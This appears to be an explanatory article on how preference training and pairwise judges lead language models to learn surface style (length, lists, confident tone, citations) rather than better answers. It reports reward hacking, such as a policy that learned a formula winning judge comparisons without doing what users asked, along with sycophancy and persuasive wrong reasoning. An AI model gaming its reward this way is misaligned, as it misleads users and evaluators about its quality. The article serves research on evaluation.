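# Style matching in preference training: when language models learn a judge's surface preferences instead of better answers

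## How models are trained and ranked by pairwise judgements

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the answers a judge prefers. The judge may be a person, a language model instructed to grade, or a model built only to output a score. If the judge favours long answers, bulleted lists or a confident tone for their own sake, training can make the model produce more of these features without improving its facts or reasoning. This failure is called style matching. A similar judge often ranks the finished model too, and the changes in style then raise its rank. Training and ranking both rely on judges picking the better of two answers, and usually on the same statistical model of how judges pick.

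Preference training comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, continuing the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces the name George W. Bush, followed by text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Part of that change comes from imitating written examples and part from preference training. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, so a change in a model's style is often intended.

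### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a verdict on which answer is better. To turn a pile of such verdicts into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and the chance that answer A wins is A's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

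P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. This difference is the log-odds of a win, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing.

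A reward model is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers run it on both answers in a pair and adjust it to make the following loss small, averaged over the whole collection of pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer).

If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the model more. After training on enough pairs, the model can score answers that no person has compared.

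Nothing in this loss records why the judge chose as they did. If the chosen answers in the collection are more accurate and also longer, then length helps to predict the verdicts, and the fitted score can rise with length as well as with accuracy. (That judges do have preferences about style is the subject of a later section.)

### How developers use the score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, described a training method that much later work has followed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on written demonstrations, fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter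 GPT-3.

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever selects the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The usual aim is to

maximise E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E[r] is the average score of the policy's answers, π is the policy and π0 is the model from which training started. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. To estimate it, a program samples answers from the policy and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give them. The divergence is zero when the models agree, and it becomes large when the policy favours text that the starting model would almost never produce. The constant β sets the price of drifting.

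The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This can turn a mild preference in the judge into a nearly fixed rule in the policy. If the starting model was equally likely to write two answers whose scores differ by half a point, the judge would pick the higher-scoring one only 62% of the time by the Bradley–Terry formula. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would write that answer about 148 times as often as the other.

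Nobody can compute the ideal policy in practice, so several methods approximate it. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more probable while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and adjusts each answer's score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Because of that division, eight answers whose scores differ by hundredths can change the policy as much as eight whose scores differ by whole points.

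Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives an answer's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This term cancels when two answers are compared, and DPO uses the rest of the score in the Bradley–Terry loss.

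In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. This requires no training, but it still shifts the distribution of answers, by a divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Developers sometimes fine-tune the model on the winning answers, which is called rejection sampling. Developers now combine several of these methods over many rounds, and for mathematics and code they add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Preference judgements remain the main signal where no such check exists, as in advice or creative writing.

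### Ranking finished models

People also use this kind of comparison to rank finished models. The best-known public ranking is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes before seeing the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because it is hard to establish a consistent marking scheme among so many people. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

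The site began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. In December 2023 it switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported "significantly more stable ratings". The formula is the same one used for reward models, except that each score belongs to a model instead of a single answer. Since June 2026 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has also listed a ranking of AI agents that draws on behaviour, such as how often users express disapproval, but the text ranking still uses votes.

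Arena reports its scores on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained at the launch, in *Chatbot Arena*, that a base-10 logistic curve converts the gap between two ratings into a probability of winning. By the chess convention, a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so one unit of log-odds equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Design Arena, a separate voting site, states the same convention for its own ratings.

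LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the release of the site's ranking code, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro first with a rating of 1124 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tenth with 1061, based on votes published in July 2025. Dividing the 63-point gap by 174 gives log-odds of 0.36, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.36)) is 0.59, so the first model should beat the tenth in about 59% of their comparisons. This percentage is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with ties usually counted as half.

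Small preferences among judges can move a model several places near the top of a leaderboard. Raising a model's win rate from 50% to 55% would add about 35 points to its rating, enough to lift the tenth model in that table to third place.

Collecting votes is slow, so developers also use benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a language model does the judging. For each prompt in a fixed list, the judge compares a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The result is a win rate against the baseline. Chiang and colleagues list AlpacaEval among benchmarks that use GPT-4 to approximate human judgement. The second version of Arena-Hard uses GPT-4.1 as its judge by default.

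### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people care about. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further gains on the proxy make the true quality worse. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns higher rewards even on new prompts, but the true quality of its answers falls as the reward rises.

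Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the problem its standard experimental form in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels for their measurements was too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies using PPO and best-of-n. At each stage they scored the results with the gold model.

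The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose more slowly and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is lost by d = a/b. The researchers chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

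Because the gold score fell rather than levelling off, Gao and colleagues concluded that the proxy's errors could not all be independent, normally distributed noise. With only that kind of noise, selecting for a high proxy score would be inefficient but would not lower the true score. If the noise had as much variance as the true score, for example, half of each gain would be real, however hard one selected. A systematic error, such as a bonus for some feature that the policy can always add, is a more plausible explanation, although their experiment did not identify the features.

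The KL penalty was a weaker safeguard than one might hope. In their PPO runs, it acted much like stopping training early. The policy moved less far from the starting model, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher. They warned that this result may depend on the training settings. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, regardless of whether the changes are improvements.

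How far it is safe to optimize depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

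### The same preferences in training and grading

In all these experiments the gold model defines quality. If it favours long answers, then long answers are better by definition, and measured quality won't fall when a policy learns to write them. Something similar happens outside the laboratory, though less deliberately. Developers fit reward models to people's votes, then have the finished policy ranked by people's votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company shares de-identified conversation data with model providers and lets them test unreleased variants under codenames before they decide which to publish. Language models likewise supply both training labels and benchmark verdicts.

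*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a second judge is a check on the first only where their preferences differ. The researchers used gradings from a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train policies by GRPO. The training score rose but the gold score fell when the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, whereas both scores rose when the judges reasoned before scoring. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B had learned a formula that earned high scores without doing what the user had asked. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the same policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training,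 judged those comparisons.

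## What counts as style, and when matching it is a failure

An answer has substance, S: its facts, its reasoning, how complete it is and whether it does what the user asked. It also has style, T, meaning features of presentation such as length, formatting, tone and phrasing, which can change while the substance stays the same. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, use this notation for research proposals. For them S includes the research problem and the proposed mechanism, and T includes verbosity, confidence and emphasis on novelty. If J is the judge's score, the effect of a change in style alone is

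Δ = J(S, T′) − J(S, T).

For a judge that ignores style, Δ stays close to zero.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that gave different scores to two correct answers to the same question, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". One received 7.719 and the other 7.469. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means the higher-scoring phrase should be preferred 56% of the time, although both mean the same thing. One training method treated the pair as a real preference and pushed the scores further apart.

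### Three premises

The claim that a model has learned to match its judge's style rests on three premises:

- Sensitivity: the judge's score moves when T changes and S does not.
- Amplification: training makes the rewarded T more frequent in the model's answers.
- Excess: the model's score rises by more than the improvement in S can explain.

Testing a judge's sensitivity to style requires pairs of answers that differ only in style, and these are hard to make. Ji and colleagues had a language model write 15 variants of each of 600 research ideas. Two annotators then checked 320 pairs and judged that 93% had kept their scientific substance. Some other variants changed the substance on purpose, by removing the support for an idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. These are a control, because a judge that gives everything the same score also looks unbiased. OpenReviewer, a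 model fine-tuned to review papers, came close to doing that. When it received a fixed set of background abstracts, style barely changed its scores, but it also never scored the stronger version of an idea above the weaker one.

For amplification there is an exact condition. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive it for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Under the ideal policy described in the previous section, the feature's frequency changes by

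p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) / Z,

where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature. The terms m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(r/β) for answers with and without it, and Z is the average over all answers. Suppose 20% of answers contain a list, and m1 is twice m0. The ideal policy then uses lists in 33% of its answers. If the starting model never uses lists, p is zero and nothing changes.

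This condition compares answers as the model writes them, without holding S fixed. Lists can therefore become more common during training because better answers tend to contain them, even if the judge doesn't favor lists. An increase in a feature alone doesn't show that the judge rewards it for its own sake.

The excess can be written as part of a sum. Let the starting model's answer be (S0, T0) and the trained model's answer (S1, T1). The gain in score is

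[J(S1, T0) − J(S0, T0)] + [J(S1, T1) − J(S1, T0)].

The first bracket is the gain from better substance in the old style, and the second is the gain from the new style. For example, a trained model might lead its starting model by one point, a win rate of 73%. If rewriting its answers in the old style shrinks the lead to 0.4 points, a win rate of 60%, then 0.6 points came from style. The split can depend on the order of the two changes, since a judge may reward a confident tone more when the facts are right.

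The values in both brackets come from the judge. If the judge misses a factual error, the first bracket overstates the gain in substance. A full test therefore needs a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### Cases on the boundary

Numbered steps in a recipe can carry information. If only the numbering shows that the eggs go in before the flour, removing the numbers changes S. If the sentences already say "first" and "then", the numbers mostly help the cook find their place, and a judge would be right to reward that. The same numbering in a letter of condolence would not help the reader. Whether a feature is style therefore depends on the task, and a count of lists across all prompts will include both useful and decorative ones.

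Length is harder to classify as style, because a longer answer often contains more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split what a judge rewards into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. They estimated information mass with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much a text adds given the instruction. In their tests, which used GPT-4 as both judge and baseline, GPT-4 did not reward length alone. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones, but when the researchers pasted an answer three times over, which added length without information, its win rate against the original fell below 50%.

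A more informative answer isn't always better, because an invented detail can add as much entropy as a true one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers about images, where the more informative answer was sometimes wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when these misleading cases made up 32% of the data, but did only slightly better than guessing when the share was 50%.

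Hu and colleagues also compared models before and after DPO. Training still raised the models' scores when the judge compared their answers with reference answers of similar length, but by less than on the ordinary benchmark. A smaller gain after correcting for length is probably common. The correction can also remove too much of the gain, since a reasoning question may need a long explanation.

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" is both a matter of tone and a claim about how likely the answer is to be right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) treats it as style and tests the effect of adding hedges to answers whose correctness was already known. Human judges, who had a reference answer, graded 87.0% of the hedged answers correctly and 87.3% of the plain ones. Hedges affected the language models of that period more. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of its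 comparisons with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 22.8% when its answers contained hedges.

The hedges in that experiment carried no information, because the researchers attached them to right and wrong answers alike. In other settings, hedges can matter a good deal. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed people the opening of a model's reply to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied less on hedged replies. Rathi et al. also prompted models to state their confidence on multiple-choice questions. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong, compared with 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Llama's accuracy was about the same whether it sounded sure or unsure.

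A hedge belongs to S when it tracks the chance of error and the reader has to decide how far to trust the answer. A misplaced hedge can lead people to reject a correct answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a model wrongly flagged some of its correct messages as uncertain, and people's acceptance of those messages fell from 87% to 49%, though there were only 13 such cases. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation, so even a careful translation can change how readers interpret a hedge.

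The presence of a citation is a matter of style, while what the cited page contains is a matter of substance. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it. When they regressed votes on the number of citations of each kind, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. The result is correlational, and answers with many citations may have had other merits.

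Researchers seem to judge citations more critically. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, which 102 researchers had judged with access to the sources. After controlling for length and the amount of unique content, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's relative number of citations went with a 3.5-point fall in its chance of winning, while greater variety of sources went with a 1.8-point rise. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, the human judges also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, so at least some readers treat citations as part of an answer's substance. The two studies differ in their raters, questions and controls, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite signs.

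### Is it wrong to reward style?

One objection is that people want good style, so a judge who rewards it is reporting a real preference, not making an error. Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang partly agree. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, they write that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". They imagine one model that gives correct but terse answers, and another that is less reliable but writes long, well-formatted ones. They call the first better on substance and the second better on style, and decline to say which is better overall.

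Tastes also differ, so it is harder to call any particular preference a mistake. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed separate model rankings for 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. They measured how well each user's ranking agreed with the overall one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals.

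The second figure is less dramatic than it looks because it rests on few votes per person. The votes date from 2023, and the average user had submitted 59 different prompts, so each of the 20 models appeared about six times per user. Rankings from so few votes would differ a lot even if everyone had the same taste, and the study does not separate this noise from real differences. The two methods also gave very different results from the same votes, which is another reason for caution. Some evidence suggests that part of the disagreement is systematic. A model that used each person's topics and writing style predicted that person's Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average user's ratings did. But the researchers tested this model on 18 people, whose results they had also used to choose its design.

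*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) supports the same objection with simulated users. GPT-5.1 did poorly with beginner and intermediate personas on standard benchmark prompts, but its win rate rose sharply when the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit those personas. The judges were language models, so the study shows that verdicts can depend on a user profile but doesn't establish that real beginners would vote the same way.

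Rewarding style is not always a mistake. A company that wants a friendlier assistant can train for friendliness, as long as it does not report the higher score as better reasoning. It is harder to reward the right amount of a style. A person who prefers an answer with two headings to one with none does not necessarily want twelve. But if the learned reward keeps rising with each heading, only the KL penalty in the training objective discourages the policy from adding more.

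*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for surface features, including length. The model used up its length budget before it reached the line where it should have given the answer. No judge had asked for that, and the reward was deliberately crude. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a milder case, in which researchers trained models to write stories that would beat human ones in a judge's comparisons. Reinforcement learning on that reward moved the stories' narrative features away from those of human writing. A method that also used human demonstrations stayed closer to human writing while still raising the win rate, so the drift was not necessary for winning.

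The people who rate answers may also differ from those who later read them. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that raters come disproportionately from technical and educated groups, who like visibly structured prose, and that training applies this taste to everyone's answers. The paper does not measure this, but it is plausible. If individual tastes diverge as much as Gârbacea and colleagues believe, a single reward averaged over many raters will suit some users badly, so their finding both supports and weakens the objection.

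An answer can match a judge's legitimate taste in style and still fail that judge by getting facts wrong. Someone who likes a confident tone presumably wants the answers to be correct too, and someone who likes citations expects them to support the text.

### Sycophancy, persuasion and imitation

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's view even when the view is wrong. It differs from style matching because it depends on how the answer relates to the prompt. A reader can spot a bulleted list without seeing the prompt, but needs the prompt to recognize agreement. Shapira and colleagues define a quantity A(x, y) for how strongly an answer y endorses the stance in a prompt x, and they measure sycophancy as the average of A over prompts with a false stance. One way to tell sycophancy from style matching is to reverse the user's stated opinion and leave the question unchanged, which reverses a sycophantic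 model's conclusion but doesn't affect a habit of writing lists.

Style and sycophancy can occur together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a model can be polite, or admit uncertainty, without endorsing a false premise, and that a judge who scores surface agreement may confuse the two. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) treat length, sycophancy and style as separate but correlated biases, and warn that suppressing one can push the model being trained towards another.

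Persuasive wrong reasoning changes an answer's substance. The model might invent evidence or build a consistent case for a false conclusion, and rewriting the answer in plain, modest prose would not fix the argument. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls this outcome of training on human feedback "persuasive sophistry". However, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a critique of the best-known experiment, argues that the experiment's reported effects are likely inflated.

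A model can also acquire a style by copying another model's outputs, with no judge involved in its training. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues gave an early demonstration that raters can mistake copied style for ability. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

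The imitators had certainly picked up ChatGPT's manner. The researchers compared their outputs with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts, and used a second ChatGPT answer as a rough upper limit:

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
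| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitators did worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, after training on the broad collection of conversations. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method, the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

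The imitators followed instructions far better than the original models, which often failed to stay on task, so the raters were responding to a useful improvement as well as to style. Part of the drop on Natural Questions may reflect a mismatch between conversational training and a test that requires an exact short answer. Imitation could also transfer knowledge when the examples were close to the test. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised the larger model's score to 27.

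Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers who lacked expertise or had little time to check could easily miss the factual errors. They left coding prompts out of the human comparison because such workers could not review them reliably. GPT-4's comparisons showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

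## What judges reward when the content is held fixed

The raters in the imitation experiment compared answers that differed in both content and style, so we can't tell from their votes how much each mattered. To test the first premise, that changing only the style of an answer changes a judge's score, researchers have to construct the answers themselves. Some give answers different faults, such as a false claim or bad grammar, and see which faults lower the score most. Others take a single answer, change one feature and ask the judge to compare the two versions.

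### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023; revised 2025) compared how heavily judges penalize different faults. Wu and Aji chose 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each in 12 ways. Six versions ran to about 100 words: a correct answer, three with increasingly serious factual errors, and two that imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The other six were the same kinds of answer at about 50 words. Minor factual errors were usually invented names or wrong numbers, and major ones were false claims or bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended fault.

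The judges were 377 crowd workers in the United States, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The workers and the two models covered every pairing in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all, while the experts judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, starting from 1000:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
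| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, but half the length | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

When GPT-4 was the judge, bad grammar lowered a correct answer's Elo rating by 711 points, while several major factual errors lowered it by 621. With the experts, the reductions were 54 and 270 points. The crowd workers rated correct answers, correct answers with bad grammar, and answers with several major errors similarly. By the Elo formula, they would pick a correct answer over one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts and 97% for GPT-4.

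The results for brevity are harder to interpret. GPT-4 rated full-length answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. Overall, the longer answer won 68% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, 67% by Claude, 57% by the workers and 52% by the experts. But a 50-word answer usually contains less information, and the prompt told the models to consider the level of detail, so GPT-4 was partly following instructions when it favored longer answers.

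Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the short correct answers (1158) above the full-length ones with several minor errors (993), reversing its overall verdict. It could evidently recognise the errors but gave them little weight in a single overall judgement. When one prompt asked for all three ratings at once, the problem partly returned, and full-length answers with one minor error scored higher on accuracy (1221) than short correct ones (1146).

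Separate questions did not help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with several major errors (955) about as accurate as short correct ones (963). They may have voted with little care. The website let them submit a verdict after 20 seconds, and their agreement with the other judges was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.11 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). GPT-4 and Claude scored 0.51 with each other. The experts' ratings are also imprecise, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

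### Removing one feature at a time

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) came closer to holding content fixed. They collected answers to Arena prompts from seven open models, selected those with a particular feature, and made a copy of each without it. This gave them 200 pairs for each of six features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". A judge that ignored the feature would choose the original about half the time, and with 200 pairs, chance would rarely move that figure by more than seven percentage points.

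They tested GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half:

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
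| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic favored every feature. The other models had strong preferences, often in different directions. FsfairX, for example, preferred the version without emojis 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not count this as a bias, but it is also a response to style, and a policy trained on that score would generally be rewarded for avoiding emojis.

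OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data intended to remove several biases. Its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The training data had not targeted either feature.

Removing a feature can also change the substance of an answer. An answer without its link, for example, no longer gives the reader a source to check. Removing bold changes much less, so this problem affects the bold results least of any in the table. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a stricter design for formatting. A language model writes an answer in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold and lists, and then removes the markup without changing a word. An automatic check confirms that no markup remains, and the researchers read 50 pairs of formatted and plain answers to make sure that both versions gave the same information.

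Zhang and colleagues also compared the chosen and rejected answers in existing preference data. Arena users and GPT-4 both tended to choose answers that were longer, used more bold, lists and exclamation marks, and sounded more affirmative. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. The answers Arena users chose averaged 192 words, 20% more than those they rejected. In AlpacaEval data, the answers GPT-4 chose averaged 325 words, 36% more than those it rejected.

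These comparisons are weaker evidence than the deletion test. The Arena and AlpacaEval data contain different prompts and answers from different models, which may explain part of the gap between GPT-4 and people. The two answers in a pair can also differ in content. In one pair that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate the preference for links, a user had asked for sentences from reliable sources containing a given phrase. The chosen answer supplied two, attributed to *The Guardian* and *Forbes*, while the rejected answer declined to quote anything. GPT-4 may have been rewarding the attempt to comply rather than the links.

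In UltraFeedback, a third collection, the answers GPT-4 chose were only 13% longer than the rejected ones. GPT-4 scored each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average was chosen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this procedure reduced the influence of format. That would fit Wu and Aji's finding that GPT-4 gave errors more weight when asked only about accuracy.

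### Comparing models' tastes with people's

A judge may be right to prefer lists, since readers may prefer them too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the same edited pairs to models and to people. The five features they studied were length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Vagueness and sycophancy are partly matters of substance. A vague answer, for example, makes fewer specific claims.

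To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The judges compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o produced both, any general effect of its rewriting should appear in both. The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority verdict of three people on each pair. The model judges were four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of preference data, and three language models prompted to judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

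The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it nearly as often. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. The prompted judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly divided.

Reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' test would count the reward models as unbiased here, because 47.5% is close to half. Bharadwaj and colleagues count them as biased, because people disliked the jargon and the models did not. Lists are the opposite case, because the models strongly prefer them and people do too. A departure from 50% indicates that the judge responds to the feature, while a departure from people's verdicts indicates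 that the response is probably unwanted.

People disliked the longer versions here but tended to choose longer answers in the Arena data, probably because a naturally longer answer often contains more information, while these rewrites mostly added padding. At least one rewrite also added new claims. In the example given for length, the original text was about exercise improving heart health, strengthening muscles and reducing stress, and the longer version added a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol.

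Bharadwaj and colleagues summarise the gap with a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs in which the model and the majority of raters chose differently. It averaged 39.4% for the reward models. This figure overstates the bias because the human verdicts were inconsistent. The researchers measured agreement among the three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Agreement on length was 71.9%, below the 75% expected if three people guessed at random between two options. Disagreement with such verdicts on single pairs may therefore be mostly noise, and the overall percentages are more informative. The vagueness questions concerned research on language processing, so the researchers rated those answers themselves, knowing what the experiment was testing.

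The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models could have learned to prefer lists from the imbalance in the training data. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the imbalance for jargon seems too small to explain much by itself.

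### Length and hedging in newer reward models

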